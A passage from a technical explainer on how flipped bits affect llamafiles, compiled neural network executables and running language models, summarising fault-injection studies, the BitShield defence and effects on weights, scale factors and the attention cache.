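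10 / 3,970 ≈ 0.25%

of random flips, or one in 400. A program of 40 MB would take about 1%, and some of those flips would land in code that the user's computer never runs. So about 99% of random flips would still hit data, almost all of it weights.

Code makes up a larger share of the file when the model is small. Qwen3-0.6B has about 600 million weights, which take up about 640 MB at the 8.5 bits per weight used in the build guide. A 40 MB program would make up about 6% of the file.

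These odds apply only to random flips. A bug in a download program or a faulty repair tool might damage the start or end of a file much more often than the middle.

### Undamaged files that don't start

The most common obstacle on Windows is file size. *llamafile*, the project's current introduction, states that Windows can't run executables over 4 GB. The LLaVA llamafile was about 30 MB under the limit. By March 2026, most of the example llamafiles exceeded it, according to Help Net Security's *Llamafile, Mozilla’s portable LLM runner, gets GPU support and a rebuilt core*. Windows users can instead download the llamafile program without a model and give it a separate GGUF file, but they lose the convenience of a single file.

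Tunney reports that the unusual launcher causes puzzling errors on WSL, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs on Windows. WSL can also start Windows programs from Linux, and this feature can interfere with a file that is both a Windows and a Linux program. Tunney advises turning the feature off if installing the loader separately doesn't help.

A crash that looks like corrupted code may have another cause. Mozilla's *Releases* page lists a fix in version 0.4.1 for a crash on older Intel and AMD processors that lacked F16C, the instructions for converting 16-bit numbers. The processor stopped at an instruction it didn't support, as it would if a bit flip had made a valid instruction invalid. Mozilla had earlier withdrawn version 0.2 because a change in Cosmopolitan broke it on Windows.

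Code signing can stop a program as well. A publisher calculates a checksum of the program and signs it cryptographically, and the operating system can then detect whether anything in the signed part has changed. This is meant to prevent tampering, but it catches accidental damage equally well. Systems enforce it differently:

- On Macs with Apple's own processors, macOS requires native programs to have a valid signature and kills a program if a page of its code doesn't match.
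- Windows normally runs a program with a broken signature, unless a security policy forbids it.
- Linux usually doesn't check signatures when it starts a program.

It is less clear how much code signing protects a llamafile. On Unix-like systems, a small loader places the llamafile's code in memory, so the operating system may check only the loader's signature. On Windows, a signature also covers data attached to the program, so signing the finished llamafile protects the weights. But adding the weights after signing makes the signature invalid even though nothing is damaged.

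A SHA-256 check can raise the same false alarm. The project's assimilate tool converts a llamafile into the native format of one operating system. This changes the start of the file, so its SHA-256 value no longer matches the published one, and the check is useful only before conversion.

### Keeping weights and software in step

New models often need new software. The release announcement *llamafile v0.10.5* gives two examples: Ternary Bonsai 27B, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or +1, and Laguna-S-2.1, a model for writing code. Both were already available as GGUF files, but older llamafile builds couldn't load them because they contained a version of llama.cpp too old to support the models' design and number formats. A user can mistake an intact file that the software can't load for a damaged one.

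A finished llamafile avoids this problem because its weights come with a version of llama.cpp that can run them. It still depends on the computer's operating system and graphics driver, and in some cases it compiles its graphics processor code on the user's machine. Hood and Tunney's promise that the weights will perform "consistently and reproducibly, forever" is therefore too strong.

The choice of graphics library can also affect a model's answers. Version 0.7 of llamafile improved how tinyBLAS, llamafile's own matrix library, adds up numbers, to make its results consistent with those of Nvidia's library. Two computers running the same older llamafile could therefore have given different answers without any damage if one used tinyBLAS and the other used Nvidia's library.

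Bundling a program with the weights also preserves the program's bugs. Llamafile 0.7 fixed a security flaw, CVE-2024-23496, but llamafiles that people had already downloaded kept the old code. To get the fix, their owners had to replace the program inside the file or open the weights with a newer program.

### Separating code damage from weight damage

Since version 0.6, the llamafile program has been able to open the weights inside another llamafile without running that file's code. The command is `llamafile -m foo.llamafile`, where `foo.llamafile` is the suspect file. A fresh copy of the program then runs the model with those weights.

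If the problem disappears, the cause is probably the launcher, the code or the default arguments of the suspect file. If it remains, the weights are more likely the cause, although a fault in the computer's memory or processor could affect both runs. Running the suspect program with a GGUF file known to be good can confirm the result.

For a fair comparison, the fresh program should be the same version as the one in the suspect file, since a newer version might itself fix or cause a problem. According to *llamafile Reloaded*, the announcement of version 0.10.0, Mozilla's download pages for older models state which version each llamafile contains. The user should also enter the intended settings by hand. Otherwise, a temperature of 8.6 in .args would disappear along with the old program, and the user might wrongly conclude that the code was damaged. A temperature of 0 makes the comparison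 easier, because the program then always picks the token with the highest score.

Checksums can narrow down the location of the damage without running the model. If unzip -t reports a bad CRC for the GGUF file, the damage is in the weights or in the settings and tokeniser stored with them. If every archived file passes but the SHA-256 value of the whole llamafile is wrong, the difference is in the launcher, the compiled code, the ZIP structure or the unused space between files.

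## Models compiled into machine code

A compiled model is a network translated into machine code specific to that network. The sizes and order of the layers are part of the instructions, unlike in a llamafile. A flipped bit in the code can therefore change the network slightly, so that it runs without an error message but computes the wrong function.

### From a trained network to a program

Two well-known compilers are TVM, which the Apache Software Foundation maintains, and Glow, from Meta. Both take a trained network exported from a library such as PyTorch and represent it as a graph of operations. They simplify the graph, for example by calculating constant parts in advance and fusing neighbouring operations. They commonly fuse a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, with the ReLU that follows it, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The compiler then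 turns each fused operation into loops suited to a particular processor, and finally into machine code.

Compiling a model produces a standard program file, or a library that another program loads, with the instructions in its .text section. PyTorch normally reads a network's structure while it runs and passes the size of each matrix to general-purpose routines, but a compiled loop over 64 channels can contain the number 64 itself. No loader compares the loop with the weights, so a bit flip that changes this number doesn't cause the kind of mismatch that makes llama.cpp reject a GGUF file.

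A compiled model's weights may be in the same file as its machine code or in a separate one. In the executables studied in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2025), the compiler TVM embedded the weights as read-only data, while another compiler, Glow, kept them in a separate file. For ResNet50, an image classifier with 23.5 million weights, the TVM file is about 90.7 MB and the Glow program about 0.3 MB.

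### How one bit changes the calculation

An instruction for an Intel or AMD processor has an operation code, or opcode, and usually some operands, which specify the numbers, memory addresses or registers (small stores inside the processor) to use. A flipped bit in an operand makes the processor do the right operation on the wrong data. If the flipped bit is in the opcode, it can produce a different instruction and, because instructions vary in length, change where the next instruction starts.

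Chen, Yuan and colleagues give an example in *BITSHIELD*. The two bytes 89 C3 copy a number from one register to another. In binary, 89 is 10001001, and flipping its second bit gives 11001001, or C9. C9 is a one-byte instruction that releases the function's working memory, so the processor then reads the remaining byte, C3, as a separate instruction, "return". The function ends before finishing its calculation. If it was calculating a layer's output, the memory for that output may still contain only zeros, so the later layers receive the same zeros for every image.

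Chen and colleagues analysed 60 harmful bit flips by hand, all in an executable of LeNet, a very small network for reading digits. In 22 cases, the program skipped part of its work. A compiled model splits each layer's work among several parallel threads, and any threads that a layer doesn't need go straight to the end of the function. One flip made the program compare the wrong register with the limit of 40. That register held a memory address, a number far larger than 40, so every thread went straight to the end and the layer computed nothing.

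In 18 cases, the flip corrupted the address of a layer's input or output. One flip destroyed an instruction that helped compute where each thread should write its results, so all the threads wrote to the same place.

Another 14 flips shifted data out of alignment. Each number takes four bytes, and one flip caused the program to write data two bytes away from the correct address. The program later read from the original positions, so each value it read combined halves of two neighbouring numbers. The least significant bits of one number ended up in the exponent's position. Some of the resulting values were around 100 million and far outweighed the rest of the calculation.

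In two cases, the flip shortened a filler instruction, which compilers insert so that the next real instruction starts at a convenient address. The processor then read the last filler byte as the start of a new instruction and misread what followed. These four groups total only 56 flips because the published counts for one set of 30 add up to 26.

### How many code bits are harmful

Chen and colleagues built 16 executables, 15 from image classifiers and one from an image generator. They flipped one code bit at a time and ran the model. For classifiers, they counted the bit as harmful if accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, which is 10% with ten classes. In one ResNet50 executable, a single flip cut accuracy from 87.20% to 11.00%.

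| Network and training images | Compiler | Tested code bits | Harmful bits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, photographs | TVM | 311,808 | 8,091 | 2.59% |
| GoogLeNet, photographs | TVM | 903,408 | 23,136 | 2.56% |
| DenseNet121, photographs | TVM | 1,317,424 | 35,109 | 2.66% |
| Quantised ResNet50, photographs | TVM | 728,712 | 15,846 | 2.17% |
| Quantised GoogLeNet, photographs | TVM | 1,384,904 | 11,588 | 0.84% |
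| Quantised DenseNet121, photographs | TVM | 2,666,280 | 13,944 | 0.52% |
| ResNet50, photographs | Glow | 414,600 | 10,296 | 2.48% |
| LeNet, digits | TVM | 68,800 | 1,733 | 2.52% |
| DCGAN (the generator), digits | TVM | 220,560 | 16,634 | 7.54% |

The other seven executables contain ResNet50, GoogLeNet or DenseNet121 trained on digits or pictures of clothes, and their shares range from 2.10% to 3.14%. The weighted average across all 16 is 2.00%. Averaging the counts in the results table gives about 16,800 harmful bits per executable, but the paper's text gives 16,599. *Unveiling Signle-Bit-Flip Attacks on DNN Executables* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that figure for a larger set of 21 executables.

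The generator's 7.54% is not directly comparable with the other shares, because a generator has no classification accuracy. Chen and colleagues counted a flip as harmful if 85% of the generated digits changed into other digits, or if either of two image measures rose above its 85th percentile.

All these percentages refer to the tested bits. A note in the paper describes those bits as the whole code section, but the file sizes in the paper contradict this. The generator's code section is 42.4 KB, or roughly 340,000 bits, so the test covered just under two-thirds of it. The largest code section has about 6.8 million bits, but the largest test covered only 2.7 million. Chen and colleagues explain that for Glow they left out code not used to run the network, and they may have done the same for TVM. If none of the generator's untested bits is harmful, the share of harmful bits in its code section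 is just under 5%, rather than 7.54%.

Compiler settings also change the share of harmful bits. AVX2 instructions handle eight 32-bit numbers at once. Without them, TVM used shorter, older instructions, and the share rose from 2.59% to 4.09% in ResNet50 trained on photographs. Shorter instructions have fewer possible opcodes, so a flip is more likely to turn one valid opcode into another. The most common harmful flip in the versions without AVX2 hit the opcode for multiplication, whereas with AVX2 most of the common harmful flips hit operands.

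### What the other flips do

The other 98% of tested flips had no effect, caused a smaller loss of accuracy or crashed the program. Chen and colleagues don't say how many flips had each effect, since their definition of a harmful bit excludes crashes. They also flipped bits in real memory in 45 runs and recorded no crashes. But they had chosen bits that were likely to ruin the model without crashing it, so the result can't be applied to random damage.

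Some code damage causes smaller losses of accuracy. The BitShield study simulated attackers who chose the mildest damage that still reduced accuracy by at least 3%. The damaged models kept an average accuracy of 80.37%.

The closest figures on crashes come from OpenBLAS, a general library of matrix routines. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) reversed the library's 154,554 conditional jumps one at a time, so that the program took the wrong branch, and ran ResNet50 after each change. Of these reversals, 85 lowered accuracy, 148 caused a crash or a timeout, and the remaining 99.8% had no effect.

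Crashes and timeouts were therefore nearly twice as common as lower accuracy. This experiment changed only jumps, so the ratio could differ for other kinds of damage. The share of reversals that lowered accuracy is far below the 2% that Chen and colleagues found. ResNet50 probably uses only a small part of a general library, whereas a compiled model contains little beyond the code for its own network.

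### One answer for every input

A classifier with damaged code often assigns most inputs to the same class. The BitShield study scanned 13 executables and found that an average of 2.88% of the tested code bits were harmful. Of those, 80.53% had this effect. The scan is not fully independent of the earlier results, because the same research group ran it and its three quantised results match the earlier ones exactly.

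The favoured class depends on the network and its training. In the TVM version of ResNet50 trained on digits, 7,699 of the 9,803 harmful bits made "1" the most common answer.

This pattern is useful for diagnosis. On ten equally common classes, a model that always gives the same answer has 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing, but counting how often the model gives each answer distinguishes the two. The pattern was weaker in the only model with 1,000 classes, where 45.30% of harmful bits had this effect.

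The generator could lose variety in a similar way. After one flip, it produced almost only 1s and 9s, although it drew the 9s in two styles. Another flip kept the right digits but spoiled the image quality, and a third ruined both. The first result is the hardest to notice because each image looks normal on its own.

### Harmful bits shared by different models

Chen and colleagues also trained each network separately on photographs, digits and clothes, then compared the resulting executables, which had the same structure but different weights. About half of the harmful bits in one executable were harmful in all three. ResNet50 had 4,334 of these shared bits and GoogLeNet had 12,422. In quantised GoogLeNet, only about 17% of the harmful bits were shared.

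They explain this with a tiny network that has a two-by-two grid of weights. Suppose training has left only the top-right weight nonzero, and a flip makes a loop stop after the left column. The program never reaches that weight, so its total is always zero. In an untrained network with four weights of similar size, the left column would still contribute, and the answer might stay the same. Training tends to make networks rely heavily on particular inputs, so skipping the same step can ruin many trained models.

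A list of harmful bits from one fault-injection test should therefore remain partly valid after retraining if the machine code stays the same. A different compiler version or setting can move the instructions and make the list useless.

### Why quantisation helps less

Quantisation protects weights because a flipped bit can't turn a small integer into an enormous number. Earlier attacks on weights needed 2 to 23 times as many flips to ruin a quantised model. Quantisation doesn't protect the loops and addresses in a compiled model, and it adds code to convert numbers between formats.

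All three quantised models had a smaller share of harmful bits than their full-precision versions, but they also had more code. With quantisation, the total number of harmful bits almost doubled for ResNet50, fell by half for GoogLeNet, and fell to about 40% of the original for DenseNet121. When Chen and colleagues attacked quantised executables in real memory, they needed 1.4 to 1.6 bit flips on average, barely more than for the full-precision ones.

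### Code damage against weight damage

In the TVM version of ResNet50 trained on photographs, about one in 39 tested code bits is harmful. But the code is a tiny part of the file, which is nearly all weights:

90,700,000 × 8 / 8,091 ≈ 90,000

A random flip in the file therefore has about one chance in 90,000 of hitting a known harmful code bit. About 62,000 random flips would give an even chance of hitting at least one, and nearly all of them would land in the weights.

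The odds are worse for models with fewer or smaller weights:

- DenseNet121 has 7 million weights, and about one bit in 6,200 of its file is a harmful code bit.
- If quantised ResNet50 uses one byte per weight, the figure is about one in 12,000.
- In LeNet's file of about 90 KB, it is roughly one in 400.
- In Glow's 0.3 MB program for ResNet50, it is around one in 250, because the weights are elsewhere. However, a file this small would receive about 300 times fewer random flips than the 90.7 MB file.

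Code is more vulnerable than weights when an attacker chooses which bits to flip. Chen and colleagues needed an average of 1.4 flips to ruin an executable through its code, compared with 12 to 24 in three earlier studies that targeted weights. Many attacks on weights use quantised models, so the gap may be smaller at full precision. Harmful bits are spread fairly evenly through the code, while those in the weights tend to be in the first or last few layers, according to Chen, Yuan and colleagues.

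### Applying the results to larger models

The largest network in these experiments has about 1/300 as many weights as a 7-billion-weight language model. Chen and colleagues used TVM 0.9.0 and an old revision of Glow, mainly on Intel and AMD processors. They report similar weaknesses on ARM processors but give no numbers. They also tried recurrent networks, an older design for processing text, but found that neither compiler supported them well enough. Yan, Qiu and Zhang later found harmful code bits in executables from a development version of TVM 0.18, so the problem isn't limited to the older release.

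None of these studies tested a large language model. The same kinds of failure should occur in one, since a compiled language model also needs loops, addresses and usually threads. The percentages could be quite different, though. If a 4 GB compiled model had as many harmful code bits as DenseNet121, about 1 in 900,000 random flips would hit one.

ResNet50 and GoogLeNet had almost identical shares of harmful bits on photographs, although only ResNet50 has residual connections. These connections carry the existing vector past a layer, so they might be expected to soften the loss of that layer. Part of the reason they didn't may be that TVM can fuse a convolution and the residual addition into one function. If that function returns early, the program loses the existing vector as well.

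### BitShield

BitShield extends TVM to insert checks for damaged code and weights during compilation. Checking only the weights can't detect a changed instruction, and a bit flip can also disable the checks themselves, because they are part of the compiled code. In the early-return example, the function would return before reaching any check placed later in it.

BitShield therefore uses two linked checks. The first calculates a checksum of the code before every layer runs and deliberately crashes the program if the result differs from the value stored at compilation. The crash alerts the user to damage that would otherwise go unnoticed.

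The second check examines how the model reached its answer. A classifier's output, y, is a list of probabilities, one for each class. BitShield compares it with u, an even split among all the classes, and calculates how the difference between them would change if the last layer's weights, w, changed slightly:

g = ∂D(u, y) / ∂w

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. BitShield adds up the absolute values in g and compares the total with the totals for the training data. The accepted range extends past the lowest and highest training totals by 30% of each one's distance from the average. For example, if the training totals ran from 2 to 10 with an average of 5, the accepted range would be from 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.1 to 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 11.5.

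The compiler links the checks by scrambling some of the numbers the second check needs, using the correct code checksum as the key. The running program unscrambles them with the checksum of its current code. If the code has changed, the key is wrong and the numbers become nonsense. The total should then fall outside the accepted range, even if the flip disabled the first check.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues tested BitShield in 7,500 simulated attacks on ten full-precision classifiers. The attackers knew how BitShield worked and tried to avoid it. It prevented 97.51% of the attacks, including all of those on code and 92.52% of those on weights. However, it detected only about 63% while the model was running. In most of the other cases, the attacker found no usable bits or did too little damage to count as successful.

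The protected models were 2.47% slower on average and 8.22% slower in the worst case, the model with 1,000 classes. In two models checked for false alarms, normal test images caused none at the standard setting. Images unlike the training data triggered an alarm in up to 1.32% of cases.

The study didn't measure the detection rate for accidental damage, which could be different. A single flipped bit always changes the code checksum, so BitShield should detect most accidental flips in the code, unless they crash the program first or disable the checks. Damage to the weights is harder to detect because only the second check covers them, and a small change may leave that check's total within the accepted range.

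BitShield also needs training data to set that range. Yan, Qiu and Zhang point out that BitShield doesn't work for quantised models in which the program can't calculate g. Their alternative, ObfusBFA, inserts random do-nothing instructions to move harmful bits to new positions. This makes it harder for an attacker to hit a known bit, but it doesn't protect against accidental flips.

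## What a flipped bit does inside a running model

A random bit flip nearly always hits a weight, and the model then runs with one wrong number. The size of the error depends on which bit flipped and on the format of the weights.

### One weight in three formats

Float16 and bfloat16 are the usual 16-bit formats for fractional numbers. Both have a sign bit, some exponent bits, which set the order of magnitude, and some fraction bits, which set the digits. Float16 has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Bfloat16 has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, so it covers a far wider range with fewer digits. In both formats, an ordinary number has the value

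±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − bias)

where the fraction lies between 0 and 1 and the bias is 15 in float16 and 127 in bfloat16. The weight 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its exponent bits hold 14 in float16 (01110) and 126 in bfloat16 (01111110), and its fraction is zero.

An 8-bit integer format stores a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a scale factor. With a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.5 becomes the integer 50, or 00110010 in binary. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it changes the integer to 50 − 128 = −78 and the weight to −0.78.

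| Flipped bit | Float16 | Bfloat16 | 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit | 0.5005 | 0.5039 | 0.51 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.75 | |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 | |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0.002 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | |
| Top bit (the sign in float16 and bfloat16) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.78 |

Only one of the 16 possible flips makes a weight of 0.5 enormous. The same is true of most weights, because almost all are smaller than 2 and so have a 0 in the highest exponent bit. For weights below 1, changing that 0 to a 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536 in float16 and by about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in bfloat16. Flipping any other exponent bit has a much smaller effect. For a weight of 0.02, the largest increase from these flips is 16-fold, to 0.32.

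Many exponent flips make a weight smaller. A weight reduced to 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰, for example, is practically zero, so the flip has effectively deleted it. A trained network usually still works after losing one weight, but a few "super weights" are so important that losing one can ruin the model.

At a scale of 0.01 per step, the worst single-bit flip in a signed 8-bit weight changes it by 128 steps, or 1.28, and the damaged weight still lies between −1.28 and 1.27.

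### Infinity and "not a number"

A floating-point value whose exponent bits are all ones is infinite if its fraction is zero and NaN otherwise. Flipping the highest exponent bit therefore turns 1 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN. A single flip can't turn 0.5 into infinity or NaN, because its exponent contains two zeros in both formats.

A damaged weight that is still finite can also produce infinity in the next calculation. The largest finite float16 number is 65,504, so multiplying a damaged weight of 32,768 by an input of 2 gives infinity if the program stores the result in float16.

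NaN spreads quickly because any sum that includes it is also NaN. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum over the whole input vector, so one NaN in the vector makes every output NaN. If the NaNs reach the token scores, the effect depends on how the program chooses tokens. PyTorch's function for finding the highest score treats NaN as the highest, so a program that always takes the top token may print the same one over and over. A program that chooses tokens at random according to their scores normally stops with an error about invalid probabilities.

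### A damaged scale factor

In llama.cpp's common 8-bit format, weights are stored as integers, and each block of 32 shares one float16 scale. If the highest exponent bit of a 0.01 scale flips, a weight stored as 50 becomes about 32,800 instead of 0.5, and every other nonzero weight in the block grows by the same factor. A flip in the scale's sign bit reverses the sign of all 32 weights. Some of llama.cpp's 4-bit formats also have a higher-level scale shared by 256 weights, so one flip in that scale corrupts all 256.

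Highest exponent bits are much rarer in this format than in float16, though. A block has 32 × 8 + 16 = 272 bits, and only one of them is the highest exponent bit of a scale, compared with one in every 16 bits of a float16 tensor.

### From one weight to the whole vector

A layer calculates each output as a weighted sum of its inputs. If one weight is wrong by Δ, one output is wrong by Δ times the matching input and the layer's other outputs are still correct, but later steps spread the error.

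The feed-forward part of a transformer block expands the vector, for example from 4,096 numbers to 11,008, and then contracts it again. A wrong weight in the expanding layer distorts one of the 11,008 numbers. The contracting layer, called the down-projection, uses that number in all 4,096 of its outputs, so each receives a small part of the error. A wrong weight in the down-projection distorts only one of the 4,096 outputs, but the residual connection adds the whole error directly to the model's running total.

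Normalisation then determines whether the rest of the vector survives. Suppose the numbers in the vector are all around 1 and the error makes one of them equal to M. The root-mean-square size of the vector is then about

√(1 + M²/4,096)

and normalisation divides every number by it. With M = 2 this is almost exactly 1, so the other numbers barely change. M has to reach about 111 before the others shrink to half their size. Once M is in the thousands, the damaged number comes out at about 64, the square root of 4,096, however large M is. A bigger error therefore does little extra harm until the arithmetic overflows.

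This explains much of why the effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. With ordinary inputs, a flip that changes a weight from 0.02 to 0.32 can't produce an error anywhere near 111, but one that changes it from 0.02 to 1,300 can. Older models use a version of normalisation that also subtracts the average. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of brief calculation errors, reports that one large error distorts both the average and the measured spread of the vector.

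In bfloat16 the error may be too large even for normalization to handle, because the square of 10³⁸ exceeds the range of the 32-bit numbers in which programs usually calculate the root-mean-square. The result is infinite, and dividing by it turns the whole vector into zeros, so the block receives no information about that token.

Small errors tend to fade instead. The running total still contains them, but each later block adds its own, mostly correct, result.

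### From the scores to the text

If "Paris" has a score of 12 and "Lyon" has 9, a program that picks the token with the highest score will still pick "Paris" after an error moves each token's score by 0.1. If the scores are 12 and 11.95, the same error can make it pick "Lyon". Small damage therefore changes the text mainly where two tokens were nearly tied.

If a flipped bit changes one token, the model continues from that token, so the rest of the text can differ completely even if the remaining calculation has no errors. The new text may still be correct, because there are many ways to write a working program or explain an answer. But if the answer is a single name and the flip makes it wrong, no later text can correct it.

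### How much accuracy a single flip costs

Huang, Di and Li (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Not All Errors Are Equal*. They built a fault-injection tool, LLMFI, and tested three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Google's Gemma 7B. The 13 tasks covered reasoning, foreign languages, mathematics and programming. They flipped one random bit in each run, in either a stored weight or an intermediate result, and repeated the test ten times for every question. The models ran in float16 and always chose the highest-scoring token.

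The flip happened while the model was reading the prompt, while it was producing the first token, or later. These are the average accuracies of the three models, in per cent, on four of the tasks:

| Task | No fault | Intermediate result, reading prompt | Weight, reading prompt | Intermediate result, first token | Weight, first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions, multiple choice) | 76.31 | 75.73 | 74.93 | 73.41 | 75.82 |
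| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.71 | 82.81 | 82.05 | 79.47 | 83.12 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.22 | 60.39 | 59.29 | 59.97 | 59.02 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.43 | 40.18 | 38.23 | 38.48 | 37.43 |

The largest average loss on any task was about 5 points, on HumanEval. From a starting score of 42, that is about 12% of the problems the models would otherwise have solved. The largest loss by a single model was also on HumanEval, where Gemma lost 5.3 points.

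In multiple-choice tasks, flips after the first token made almost no difference, because the first token was already the answer. In longer answers, the effect of a flip's timing is harder to predict. Huang and colleagues took one GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step between steps 4 and 64. The model still answered correctly nearly every time after faults at most steps, but faults at two of the steps reduced accuracy by up to 10%. They suggest that these steps produce tokens that the rest of the reasoning depends on, such as a number in a calculation.

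### One bit accounts for most of the loss

Some bit flips do much more damage than others, which an average over random flips doesn't show. Huang and colleagues also tested flips at fixed bit positions while Phi was reading BoolQ prompts. Flipping the highest exponent bit of an intermediate result cut accuracy from 84.00% to 62.79%. About 62% of the questions in BoolQ have the answer "yes", so a model that answered "yes" every time would do about as well.

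A random flip hits that bit one time in 16. If the other 15 positions had no effect at all, the average loss would be

(84.00 − 62.79) / 16 ≈ 1.3 points

and the loss that Huang and colleagues measured with random positions, for the same model, task and stage, was 1.29 points. The agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that one bit position causes most of the damage. Someone who tests a float16 model with a few dozen random flips could easily see no effect, simply because few of them hit the highest exponent bit.

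Huang and colleagues rank quantised integers as the most robust format, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Bfloat16's last place is consistent with its bit layout. Eight of its 16 bits are exponent bits, compared with eight of 32 in float32, so a random flip is more likely to hit one. Float16 and bfloat16 each have one highest exponent bit in 16, but flipping it does less harm in float16. The integers' first place probably depends on where the flip lands, since a flip in a scale factor can be as harmful as one in a float16 weight. Huang and colleagues don't report results for scale factors separately.

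### Brief errors and lasting damage

On programming tasks, a corrupted weight, which stays wrong until the program reloads it, did more harm than a brief processor error. When the bit flipped while the model was reading the prompt, HumanEval accuracy was 40.18% with a brief error and 38.23% with a corrupted weight. A brief error that changes neither the current token nor the model's stored context doesn't affect the rest of the answer, but the model uses a corrupted weight again for every new token. On multiple-choice questions, a brief error during the first token did more harm than a corrupted weight. Huang and colleagues argue that the brief error directly disturbs the result that determines the answer, while a corrupted weight has little chance to do harm in a single step.

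Brief errors can also crash the program. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the operands of individual instructions on a graphics processor (GPU) while it ran six small language models. A single flip led to a crash or changed output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. Many of the crashes came from corrupted memory addresses, which pass through the same registers as the numbers in the calculation. A corrupted weight rarely causes a crash because the program uses weights only as data, not as addresses.

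Chai and colleagues examined 200 cases in which the model finished running but its output had changed. A wrong number caused 89% of them, and a wrong address caused the rest. One flip turned 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10³⁷, a value that large being possible because GPUs often calculate in float32 even when the weights have 16 bits. Flipping the highest exponent bit again had the worst effect, silently changing the output in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits.

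### Which layers are most sensitive

An early error passes through more layers, which can correct it or spread it. In LLMFI's tests, the last three or four blocks were the most sensitive. Phi's accuracy on ARC was consistently but only slightly lower with errors in the last three blocks (80.16% to 80.39%) than with errors in the first 29 (81.26% to 82.21%).

Other studies got different results. *ReaLM* found earlier layers more vulnerable. Chai and colleagues found that the pattern varied by model. The first layer was by far the most vulnerable in Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, while layer 18 stood out in Qwen3 with 0.6 billion. The results may differ partly because the studies counted errors differently. Chai and colleagues counted any changed token as an error, so an early disturbance that changes the wording counts even if the answer is right. LLMFI's test scored only the chosen answer.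 An engineer can't use a layer's depth alone to predict how serious the damage will be.

The evidence on the down-projection is stronger. When Huang and colleagues injected errors into this layer's output in the last block, BoolQ accuracy fell by 7.2 points in Phi, 10.0 in DeepSeek and 10.4 in Gemma. The expanding layer was the most robust part of the block. The researchers explain that expansion spreads an error over more numbers, while contraction concentrates it, so they propose protecting mainly the layers that shrink the vector or keep it the same size.

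A layer's position may matter more than its size. The down-projection's results go straight into the running total, while the expanding layer's results must first pass through another layer. *ReaLM* found that the last layer of the attention part was also among the most sensitive. Its results also go straight into the running total, and contraction can't explain its sensitivity because it usually leaves the length of the vector unchanged.

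No later layer can correct errors in the matrix that produces the token scores, and Chai and colleagues found this matrix to be the most vulnerable component in all six models. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18% of the errors that reached the matrix's output led to a wrong result. The figure was roughly 3% to 6% for attention and feed-forward layers, and generally below 2% for normalisation. Normalisation can still do harm because, although an error in its output leaves the running total intact, an enormous number in its input suppresses everything else in the vector.

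### Errors in the attention cache

To avoid repeating work, a language model stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token in every attention layer. These stored vectors are called the attention cache, or KV cache. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token with the keys to calculate how much of each value to use. A brief error while the model processes the prompt can corrupt the cached vectors and affect the rest of the answer, even after the processor has recovered.

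Bits can also flip in the cache. When Huang and colleagues injected such flips, accuracy on ARC fell by only 0.23 points in DeepSeek and 0.78 in Phi, less than when they corrupted weights. Keys and values were about equally sensitive, but Phi's layers differed a great deal. Accuracy was 82.50% with flips in layer 8 and 73.33% with flips in layer 9. Huang and colleagues suspect that some layers store more important context, but they haven't confirmed it.

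Servers often share part of the cache between users. If an operator puts the same instructions before every conversation, the server can process them once and let every request read the stored result. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) tested this arrangement in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The study flipped one bfloat16 bit at a time in the shared values of Qwen3-8B, running 150 trials for each bit position. Collapse here means that every request returns incoherent or repetitive text.

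| Flipped bit | Requests with changed text | Trials that ended in collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 19.8% | 0 of 150 |
| Highest fraction bit | 42.7% | 0 of 150 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 45.0% | 0 of 150 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 54.2% | 24 of 150 |
| Highest exponent bit | 91.9% | 127 of 150 |
| Sign bit | 45.9% | 0 of 150 |

Even flipping the lowest bit, which changes a number by less than 1%, altered the output for one request in five. The new text was usually fluent and on topic. In one example, an answer that had suggested labeling an atom "Hydrogen" or "Helium" suggested "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen" instead. The effect didn't fade over 100 further requests, and requests that didn't use the damaged block were unaffected.

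Changed text isn't necessarily worse text. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, went on to measure how often a correct answer became wrong. These are their results for the highest fraction bit:

| Task | Correct answers that changed | Share of those changes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 13% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice with written reasoning) | 64% | 6.0% |
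| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.53% | 59% |

The high share for TriviaQA is partly due to strict scoring, which counted "Tamar River" as wrong when the expected answer was "Tamar". When the researchers read the changed answers themselves, they judged 47% to be wrong. That is still much higher than the share for programming, which fits the idea that there are several correct ways to write a long answer but not a short one.

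The harm fell almost entirely on questions that the undamaged model didn't answer reliably. Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers to each question from the undamaged model and called a question fragile if at least one was wrong. On TriviaQA, fragile questions made up 11% of the total and accounted for all of the harm. A test set of easy questions could therefore show no damage.

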